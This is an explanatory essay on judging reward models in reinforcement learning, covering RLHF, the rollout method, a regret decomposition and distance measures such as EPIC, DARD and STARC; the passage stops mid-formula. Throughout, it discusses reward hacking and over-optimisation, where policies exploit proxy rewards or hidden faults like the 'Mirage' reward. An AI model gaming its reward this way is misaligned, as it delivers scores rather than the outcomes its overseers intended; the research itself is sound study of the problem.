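# Judging reward models by the policies they train, and what behaviour can and cannot show about a reward

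## What it means to judge a reward by the policy it trains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to get a high numerical score. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. Designers can check a reward function by examining the scores it assigns, or by training an agent on it and looking at what the agent does. Researchers have usually done the latter, because behaviour is what people care about. But behaviour depends on more than the reward. It also depends on the training procedure, the agent's starting point, the length of the training and the environment in which the agent is observed. Bad behaviour may therefore come from a bad reward or a bad training run, and good behaviour is weaker evidence for the reward than it looks.

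### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to what just happened. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Adding up the rewards of one run gives the return, though researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1:

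return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return. Here, "optimiser" means the whole procedure that turns a reward and a starting policy into a trained policy: the learning algorithm, its settings, its budget and its random seed.

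Writing a reward function is easy for a game with a score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave highway driving as a harder case. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb, lane changes and more, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could specify the weights with confidence. So designers often train on a proxy reward, which may differ from the intended reward, the one that would express what they want. When a policy scores high on the proxy and low on the intended reward, researchers call this reward hacking.

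### Learning a reward from comparisons

Designers who cannot write the reward down can try to learn it from human judgements. A reward function that comes from data in this way, usually a neural network, is a reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They assumed that the answers roughly follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. With r₁ and r₂ as the summed rewards of the two clips:

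P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The probability that a person prefers one option over another depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess also convert a gap in points into the odds of a win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The agent then trains on the model's scores as if the environment had supplied them.

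Applied to language models, this recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy is now the model's distribution over outputs, given a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had built, into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, which produced the starting policy. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the pairs by minimising the average of

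loss = −log σ( r(preferred output) − r(rejected output) )

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, written for a single pair. In the last stage the starting policy π₀ trained against the reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Leaving aside an extra term that kept some ordinary text prediction in the mix, PPO maximised the average of

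r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

over prompts x and over the outputs y that the current policy π produces. The subtracted term is a penalty. On average it equals β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. If an output has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty on it is 2.3β. Most of the comparisons came from policies trained by imitation alone, so the reward model had seen little of what a very different policy might write, and Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of its scores.

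### Measuring a reward model

The most common check on a reward model before it is used to train a policy is ranking accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the ground truth reward, the paper's term for the intended reward. Random guessing would score 50%. A score of 100% against human labels is unrealistic because people disagree. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50 counts as much as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1.

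A reward model can steer outputs without training the policy. In best-of-N, the starting policy produces N outputs for a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the KL divergence that this selection produces as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N did for the same amount of optimisation.

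The expensive part of judging a reward this way is finding out what people really prefer, which takes a great many labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a simulated ground truth, a 6-billion-parameter reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled pairs of outputs, and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters were trained on the labels. The experimenters could then look up the "true" score of any policy as often as they liked. Christiano and colleagues had already used a simpler simulated ground truth, a program that always picked the clip with the higher reward in the underlying task. Gao and colleagues' method measures exactly how well a policy does by the gold model's standard, but it can't detect where the gold model is wrong about people's preferences.

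### The rollout method

A rollout is a run of a policy in an environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls the usual way of evaluating a learned reward the "rollout method". The experimenter trains a policy on the learned reward, runs the policy and scores its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues described two ways to score the behaviour. If the experimenter has the intended reward, as in a benchmark with a built-in score, she computes the policy's return under it and can compare this with the return of an agent trained directly on the intended reward. If no such reward exists, as for a simulated robot meant to do a backflip, she states the goal in ordinary language and asks a person how well the agent meets it.

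Gleave and colleagues trace the method to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) looked for a reward under which an expert's behaviour is optimal. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), one of their algorithms starts with a randomly generated policy and chooses the reward that best separates the expert's behaviour from that policy. The algorithm then trains a new policy on that reward, adds the new policy to the set being compared with the expert, and chooses a reward again. Training a policy on a candidate reward was therefore part of finding a reward before anyone used it to evaluate a finished one.

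Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and they called this weakness of the idea degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so all policies do equally well and every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng built a method for imitating an expert that does not need to recover the expert's reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the middle lane or having just hit another car. Two policies with the same discounted feature totals then earn the same return whatever the weights are. They proved that an algorithm that closely matches the expert's totals will therefore perform nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, though they noted that it may never recover that reward. They tested the algorithm in simulated grids of 128 by 128 cells and reported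 the return of the best resulting policy as a fraction of the expert's. A score near 1 shows that the policy performs nearly as well as the expert, but not that the algorithm found the right weights.

This may not matter to someone who only wants a working agent, and the rollout method is appealing because it tests a reward by using it as intended, to train an agent. Comparing the raw numbers can be badly misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the optimal policy, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to quite different behaviour if they differ at one important state. Watching the trained agent avoids having to decide which numerical differences matter. Gleave and colleagues went on to propose a direct distance between rewards that ignores harmless differences, such as scale.

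Judging a reward model by the policy it trains takes a lot of computing time, since each evaluation needs a full training run. It is also hard to tell how much of the result is due to the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. This is convincing evidence about InstructGPT, but weaker evidence about its reward model, because the policy had also learned from human-written answers and was shaped by the PPO settings, the KL penalty and the ordinary text mixed into its training. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT to the policy trained by imitation alone. Both policies had learned from the human-written answers, so those answers do not explain this preference, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the reward model from that of the procedure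 that optimised it.

### The reward's share and the training's share

A little algebra makes the problem exact. Write J for the average return of a policy under the intended reward. The best policy is the one with the highest J. The optimum of the proxy is the policy that a perfect optimiser would find if it maximised the proxy reward and nothing else. The trained policy is the one that the actual optimiser delivered. Then

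J(best policy) − J(trained policy) = [J(best policy) − J(optimum of the proxy)] + [J(optimum of the proxy) − J(trained policy)]

The left side is the trained policy's regret, which is how much less intended reward it earns than the best policy. The middle term on the right cancels, so the equation is true by construction. The first bracket is the part of the regret due to the reward, which would remain even if training optimised the proxy perfectly. The second bracket is the part due to training, which is the difference in intended reward between a policy that optimises the proxy perfectly and the trained policy.

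A rollout evaluation yields only the sum. Suppose the best policy earns 100 and the trained policy earns 70.

| Situation | J(best policy) | J(optimum of the proxy) | J(trained policy) | Reward's share | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward, perfect training | 100 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct reward, poor training | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Very faulty reward, incomplete training | 100 | 40 | 70 | 60 | −30 |

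An observer sees a shortfall of 30 in all three rows, but each row needs a different response. With the faulty reward and perfect training, further training achieves nothing, and the only fix is to repair the reward. With the correct reward, better training is enough to remove the shortfall. With the very faulty reward, better training makes the agent worse, moving the policy from 70 towards 40.

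The reward's share can never be negative, since no policy beats the best one, but the training's share can, because the optimiser maximises the proxy without access to J. This happens in practice. When Gao and colleagues optimised language models against their proxy reward models, the gold score rose and then fell, so a policy from the middle of training was better than one from the end. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) reports the same rise and fall across a wide range of simulated environments and reward functions, and derives a rule for stopping before the decline. The KL penalty counts as part of the training because it keeps the policy from reaching the proxy's optimum, and a designer who adds it is in effect hoping that the training's share will be negative. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did.

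The reward's share can be large even when the proxy is nearly right. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman and colleagues (2020) prove a general bound on the regret of choosing by a proxy. The first part of the bound is small whenever there is at least one good option that the proxy does not underrate by much. The second part is the proxy's largest overestimate of any option, which is more dangerous because a perfect optimiser seeks out overestimates. Suppose a prompt has a thousand possible outputs, whose intended rewards all differ and run from 0 to 100. The reward model scores 999 of them exactly right but gives the worst one 101 instead of 0. It ranks 99.8% of all pairs correctly, yet the policy that maximises it produces the worst output every time, so the reward's share is 100.

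When a proxy has ties, the decomposition depends on which optimum one picks. The reward that is zero everywhere, for example, has many optima with different values of J. Outside benchmarks, J(best policy) is also usually unknown. Ouyang and colleagues could measure how often people preferred InstructGPT to another policy, but not how far it fell short of the best possible one, so they could not compute even the sum of the decomposition's terms.

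### False negatives and false positives

Gleave and colleagues point out that the rollout method can reject a good reward or accept a bad one. A false negative, shown in the middle row of the table, occurs when the reward is good but training fails, and the resulting poor behaviour is blamed on the reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) add in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that when a trained agent misses its goal, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the algorithm failed to learn a good policy from it.

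How far the training is at fault in such a case depends on what one means by a good reward. A reward can be good as a specification, meaning that the behaviour that scores highest on it is the behaviour people want, or good as a training signal, meaning that a real optimiser, working from a real starting policy, makes quick progress on the intended reward by training on it. A reward can be good in one sense but not the other. On some tasks, the agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons beat agents trained on the task's real reward, and they suggested that human feedback may provide a "better-shaped reward". Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. When a correct reward is hard to learn from, the decomposition sets the reward's share to zero and assigns the whole problem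 to the training's share, although a different reward might fix it. Researchers disagree about which meaning of a good reward should determine where the fault lies.

A false positive is a bad reward whose policy behaves well. Weak training can produce one. If the reward contributes 60 to the shortfall and the training contributes −55, the total is only 5, and longer training will reveal the fault. But a false positive can also survive perfect training if the test environment never triggers the faulty part of the reward.

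Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward also ranks A first, but puts C ahead of B. An agent trained on it goes to A, as the user wishes, so watching the agent reveals no problem. Suppose the user values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, while the learned reward assigns 10 to A, 0 to B and 6 to C. As long as A is reachable, the reward's share and the training's share are both zero. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the best available policy goes to B, which is worth 6 to the user, but the optimal policy for the learned reward goes to C, which is worth 0. The reward's share rises from 0 to 6 even though the reward hasn't changed. The reward's share therefore depends on both the reward and the environment, and a rollout evaluation measures behaviour in only one environment. Comparing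 the reward model's scores for B and C would have revealed the faulty order before deployment.

Michaud and colleagues found a case of this kind in a trained network. Their agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 for covering a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. They fitted a reward model directly to the true reward, which is far easier than learning a reward from people, and then fed it altered images to find out what it computed. The model gave 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 if none was, rather than checking whether the agent had reached the goal. Both rules give the same rewards in this grid because the agent hides the block when it stands on it. Policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true one. This was true even in a second grid with goals in both corners, where the model's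 rewards were badly wrong but still higher on a goal than away from it. Michaud and colleagues then imagined a grid with an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of zero.

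## Six rewards in a maze: training a policy against measuring distance

Michaud and colleagues found the fault in their reward model by inspecting its outputs, because the policies trained on it had behaved well. Gleave and colleagues tried to turn this sort of inspection into a measurement. They proposed the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which measures how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Calculating it requires the two reward functions and a sample of moves in the environment, but not training a policy on either one.

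Since the distance has to ignore harmless differences, one first has to know exactly which differences are harmless.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

One harmless change is rescaling, which multiplies every reward, and so every policy's return, by the same positive number λ.

Potential shaping is less obvious. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

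γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now gains reward when it enters a state with a high potential and loses reward when it leaves. These amounts cancel along a run, because entering a state adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts the full potential, discounted by one more factor of γ. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, and the second depends only on where the agent started, which its policy can't influence. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

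Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved a converse. If an addition to the reward isn't potential shaping, there is some reward and some environment where it makes every old optimal policy suboptimal.

Designers use shaping because it makes training easier without changing the specification. An agent rewarded only at the goal learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. Shaping with a potential that rises towards the goal gives the agent feedback at every step.

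Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if rescaling and potential shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have an EPIC distance of zero and the same optimal policies, wherever the agent starts and however the environment responds to its actions.

### Working out a distance by hand

The calculation has two steps, one for each harmless change. The first step removes the shaping by putting each reward into a canonical form:

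C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and a randomly drawn action A. The formula takes the reward for the move, adds γ times the average reward for leaving the new state, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state and a constant. If a designer raises the potential of the old state by 5, the reward for the move falls by 5, but so does the average reward for leaving the old state. The formula subtracts that average, so the canonical form doesn't change.

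The second step removes the scale. It takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a sample of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into the Pearson distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Perfectly correlated rewards have distance 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1.

An example with two rooms, left and right, is small enough to work out by hand. At each step the agent chooses which room to be in next. All four moves are equally common in the data, and γ is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for ending a step in the right room. The "disguised" reward is the true reward doubled and then shaped with a potential of 0 in the left room and 4 in the right room. The "crossing" reward is 1 for moving from left to right and 0 for every other move.

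| Move | True | Disguised | Crossing | True, canonical | Disguised, canonical | Crossing, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left to left | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.375 |
| left to right | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| right to left | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.125 |
| right to right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.125 |

To check one entry, we can start with the crossing reward for moving from left to right, which is 1. Moves from the right room earn 0 on average, so the formula adds nothing. Moves from the left room earn 0.5 on average, which the formula subtracts. It also subtracts half the average over all moves, which is half of 0.25, or 0.125. The result is 1 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

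In canonical form the disguised reward is twice the true one, so their correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. The crossing reward has a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward and a distance of 0.53. These distances rank the two rewards correctly, because an agent trained on the disguised reward goes to the right room and stays, while an agent trained on the crossing reward keeps going back so that it can cross again. Without the canonical form, the distances would have been 0.38 and 0.46 respectively, which barely distinguish the harmless disguise from the crossing reward.

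### Two rewards that agree until the agent slips

Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC distance with four rewards for a three-by-three grid. Two, Sparse and Dense, look very different but are equivalent, and their distance is 0. The other two, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. An experimenter who trained an agent on each would see the same route and could conclude that the rewards were the same, but their distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

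The difference starts to matter if the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction. Cliff has a penalty of 4 for falling off an edge beside the usual route. If the risk of slipping is serious, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row instead of the middle one and accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from the edge. The best policy for Path doesn't make this change. As in the example of states A, B and C, the two rewards lead to different best policies only when the environment changes. The distance between them reveals the disagreement beforehand because it also counts moves that the best policy would never make.

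The comparison has to remove shaping properly. Gleave and colleagues also tried a simpler method, correlating the total returns of whole episodes. But when episodes start in different places, the leftover −Φ(s₀) differs between them. In a task with a point moving along a line, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

### The maze

The main experiment puts the two ways of judging a reward next to each other. A simulated point has to find its way round a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues knew the true reward and compared six candidates with it:

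- The true reward itself.
- A regression reward, which is a network fitted directly to the true reward's values.
- A preference reward, fitted to comparisons of short clips in the manner of Christiano and colleagues, with the true reward supplying the answers.
- Two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one that sees only states and one that also sees actions. AIRL trains a reward and a policy together. The policy, called the generator, learns to imitate an expert, while the reward network learns to tell the expert's moves from the generator's.
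- Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to fool their own method.

For each reward, they trained fresh policies with PPO for a million steps each and averaged the true return over nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. A policy from the original maze would run into the moved wall, so the second maze tests whether the reward still describes the task when the old route no longer works. Returns closer to zero are better.

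| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
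| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving Mirage aside, the distance predicts the returns well. Rewards within 0.1 of the true reward produced good policies in both mazes, and rewards more than 0.4 away produced bad ones. Gleave and colleagues also checked the learned rewards at intermediate stages of fitting, and found that distance and regret tracked each other closely. But the distance predicts the size of the loss poorly. On mixed data, Mirage is less than half as far from the true reward as the AIRL reward with actions, yet the policies trained on the two are about equally bad.

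In the second maze, policies trained on the true reward scored −6.59, while policies trained on the preference reward scored −5.04, and the 95% intervals (−7.14 to −5.82 and −5.22 to −4.88) don't overlap. This result deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The scores are measured with the true reward, so no policy can score higher than one that is optimal for it. At least 1.5 of the true reward's shortfall from that optimum must therefore come from training. An experimenter who knew only the returns would have wrongly concluded that the preference reward expressed the task better than the true reward, which defines the task.

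### One reward, two verdicts

The AIRL rewards would have passed the rollout test if the test had used their generators, the policies trained alongside the rewards, instead of fresh policies. The generators scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Fresh policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

PPO is unlikely to be why the fresh policies failed, because with the same settings and budget it did well on the true, regression and preference rewards in the same maze. The large distances also suggest that the rewards are at fault. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable for the moves the generator makes, but not for the moves a new policy tries as it learns from scratch. Unlike the fresh policies, the generator also learned while the reward was still changing, so its behaviour reflects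 the whole sequence of rewards and not only the last one.

If anything, the AIRL figures overstate how well the method does, because Gleave and colleagues ran it with five seeds and kept the one with the highest true return. A researcher who reported only the generator's behaviour would have described a competent agent and missed that the reward couldn't train another one.

### A reward that hides from the data

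Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where the reward is higher than at the goal. The mirage lies far from the start, on the other side of the wall. Random movement seldom reaches it, and an expert on the way to the goal has no reason to go near it.

On random data, Mirage therefore has a distance of 0.017 and looks better than the learned regression reward. On expert data its distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. The distance revealed the fault only on the mixed data, where it was 0.397. Gleave and colleagues produced these data with a policy that switches at random between expert and random actions, so it often gets past the wall and then wanders.

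This is a point in favour of training a policy. The optimiser searches for high reward, so it found the one place where the reward was wrong without being directed there, whereas a distance depends on data chosen in advance. Gleave and colleagues reply that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, can only judge the moves that come up during the test. That's true, but the two methods test different moves. A trained policy tends to find a large overestimate within reach, but to miss errors that don't affect the best route in the test environment, such as the difference between Path and Cliff. A sample of varied moves can catch those errors.

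Poor data can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the sample to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward, which trains near-expert policies, had a distance of 0.705, while the states-only AIRL reward, which doesn't, had a distance of 0.713. Gleave and colleagues recommend data that broadly cover the plausible moves. Someone has to decide which moves are plausible, and Mirage shows that the measured distance can depend heavily on that decision.

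### What the distance costs

Avoiding policy training saves a lot of time. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five rewards on the task where a point moves along a line. Training one policy took 16 minutes 23 seconds, so training with three seeds for each of the five rewards would take just over four hours. A quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds and gave 95% intervals no wider than 0.023. The full-precision version took a little under two hours.

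These rewards took little compute to evaluate. The quick version looked up a reward about 17 million times and the full version about a billion times, because each combines every sampled move with every sampled state and action. Each look-up would take much more compute with a reward model that has billions of parameters.

A more basic limitation is that the distance needs something to measure from. In a benchmark that is the true reward. If the true reward exists but is expensive to query, Gleave and colleagues propose building a cheap stand-in once and measuring from that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the truth, the distance from a learned reward to the truth is at most 0.05 more than its distance to the stand-in. Where no true reward is available at all, they suggest comparing reward models made with different techniques or data and trusting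 the largest cluster. This seems weaker to me than it sounds in the paper's

 account, since reward models that share a mistake will also end up in the same cluster.

### A guarantee in one direction

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance implies a small regret. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one and D their EPIC distance. The regret of following the optimal policy for R̂ is at most

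16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is the coverage constant. It is the largest factor by which either optimal policy makes some move, at some moment, more often than that move occurs in the data. If the learned reward's optimal policy always makes a move that appears once in a thousand samples, K is at least 1,000.

The constant K explains the result for Mirage. Mirage's distance on expert data was tiny, but the expert almost never goes where the Mirage-optimal policy goes, so K is enormous and the bound is too loose to be useful.

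The bound is very loose as a numerical forecast. Suppose every reward is either 1 or −1, so that ‖R‖₂ is 1 and regret can't exceed 2/(1 − γ). The bound improves on that limit only if D is below 1/(8K). If the data are uniform over every combination of state, action and next state, K is at most the number of combinations, which is 405 for nine cells and five actions. With K at 405, D would have to be below 0.0003. Even the regression reward's distance of 0.026 would be too large for the bound to help once K passed 5. The theorem does show that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in untested environments, provided the data cover what the optimal policies do there. But the evidence that moderate distances are informative comes from the maze.

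A distance that ignores how the environment works can't also bound regret from below in every environment. If an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes, all policies earn the same, so regret is zero for any pair of rewards, however far apart they are.

### Moves that cannot happen

The canonical form pairs states at random, so computing it requires rewards for moves that may be physically impossible, such as a household robot jumping instantly from one room to another. Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, because a move that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. This causes no trouble for a hand-written reward, but a learned reward was not trained on such moves, so its output for them can be arbitrary.

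Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called DARD to deal with this. It keeps the two steps of EPIC but draws the next states from a model of the environment, so the canonical form uses only moves that are possible or nearly so. They compared EPIC and DARD on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. The other, Reacher, uses a robotic arm. The distances below use data from random actions.

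| Task | Learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Preference | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Robotic arm | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Robotic arm | Preference | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In the ball task, EPIC assigns a distance of 0.69 to a regression reward that trains excellent policies, close to the distance it assigns to an unrelated reward. In the arm task, it ranks the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly in both tasks, but a small increase in its distance, from 0.050 to 0.064, accompanies a large drop in return, from 82 to 33.

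To confirm the cause, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and returns random noise on impossible ones. In the task with the balls, this reward had an EPIC distance of 0.64 from the true reward and a DARD distance of 0, and policies trained on it did well.

In the same experiment's task with the balls, policies trained on the true reward averaged 9.6, while those trained on a shaped version averaged 12.0, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.2. The two rewards are equivalent, and both distances are exactly zero. The difference in averages therefore comes entirely from training, yet changing the reward removed it. A distance that ignores shaping measures whether a reward specifies the task correctly, but not how easy it is to learn from.

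DARD also has drawbacks. It needs a model of the environment and assumes that the environment will work the same way after deployment, so it gives up some of the protection against change that EPIC was designed to provide. It also works badly where neighbouring moves have almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then outweighs the differences. Wulfe and colleagues found this in the same maze that Gleave and colleagues had used. Which distance suits a learned reward depends on whether its values for impossible moves indicate problems that could appear if the environment changes, or are just noise.

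### Bounds from above and below

Neither distance comes with a lower bound on regret, and Wulfe and colleagues did not derive an upper bound for DARD either. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives both bounds for a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics.

A STARC metric is defined for a fixed environment, so it can ignore one more harmless difference between rewards. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both rooms has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so any given policy does equally well under both. EPIC counts these rewards as different because the odds might change, while a STARC metric counts them as the same. It then rescales the two rewards being compared and measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies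 in the same order.

Write J for the average return under the true reward and d for the STARC distance between the true and the learned reward. Take any two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

for some constant U. In words, if training raises the learned reward by moving from π₁ to π₂, the true return can fall by at most U times d, measured as a share of its whole range. This covers an optimiser that starts anywhere and stops anywhere, as long as it doesn't end up lower on the learned reward, whereas the EPIC theorem covers only perfect optimisation.

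The lower bound is that at least one such pair of policies always has a loss of at least L · (max J − min J) · d, for another constant L. This bound doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because a STARC metric depends on the environment. In an environment where actions have no effect, every reward ranks all policies equally and every STARC distance is zero.

The lower bound also guarantees only that some change to the policy would raise the learned reward and lower the true reward, not that training will make that change. In the example of states A, B and C, the policy that is optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the true reward, but the STARC distance is positive because switching from B to C would raise the learned reward and lower the true one. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions and show that U and L exist, but not how far apart the two bounds are.

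Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC has no upper bound of this form. EPIC can fail, for example, when two rewards have the same enormous values on impossible moves but are exact opposites on possible ones. If the data include the impossible moves, the rewards correlate almost perfectly even though they rank every pair of policies in opposite order.

On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments of 32 states, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. This is a clear improvement, though random rewards in tiny environments are very different from neural networks fitted to human choices. In a continuous version of the robotic arm task, the estimated distances were in the right order but far too high. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, and 1.71 for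 the exact opposite of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the high estimates to sampling noise that accumulates instead of cancelling. A designer can still use the estimates to rank candidate rewards, but would learn very little from a single estimate of 0.90.

### Ranking whole runs

A simpler approach is to check whether two rewards rank complete runs in the same order. Muslimani and colleagues introduced a measure that does this in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. All runs begin in the same state, which avoids the problem that varying start states caused when episode returns were compared. The coefficient is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of runs that both rewards order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it equals twice the ranking accuracy minus 1, so a coefficient of 0.9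 means the rewards agree on 95% of pairs.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had language models propose features of a task, invented possible outcomes in terms of those features, and fitted a reward to preferences between the outcomes. Their tasks were setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a simulated patient and controlling vehicles on a highway. An insulin run lasts 5,760 steps. They write that training a policy on these tasks takes a lot of computation and that finding an optimal one is intractable, so they instead used the coefficient to compare how the learned and true rewards ranked 500 runs.

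For one of the two insulin objectives, a reward learned from a language model's preference labels, which were based on a realistic written description, had a coefficient of 0.85. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description had a coefficient of 0.27. If there were no ties, these coefficients would mean agreement on about 92% and 64% of pairs. The coefficients are averages over three seeds, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.29.

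Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count it as an advantage that the coefficient depends on how a reward ranks all the runs, not only the top ones. This is an advantage for comparing specifications but a weakness for predicting what a policy will do, because a reward that ranks the worst of the 500 runs first and the rest perfectly still has a coefficient of 0.992.

The choice of runs also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took theirs from successive stages of training a policy on the true reward, but a policy trained on the learned reward may go to entirely different places. A reward like Mirage could score close to 1 because none of the 500 runs went near the mirage. Their results are good evidence that the learned rewards agree with the true ones about the sampled runs, but they don't show what an agent trained on the learned rewards would do.

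### Small errors and large regret

The same problem affects the most common check, measuring a reward model's error on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues point out that this test can show the reward model is accurate only on the distribution the data came from, and that optimising the reward changes that distribution.

A step in the proof by Gleave and colleagues shows how much this can matter. If ε is the average absolute error of the learned reward on the data, the regret of its optimal policy is at most

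2Kε / (1 − γ)

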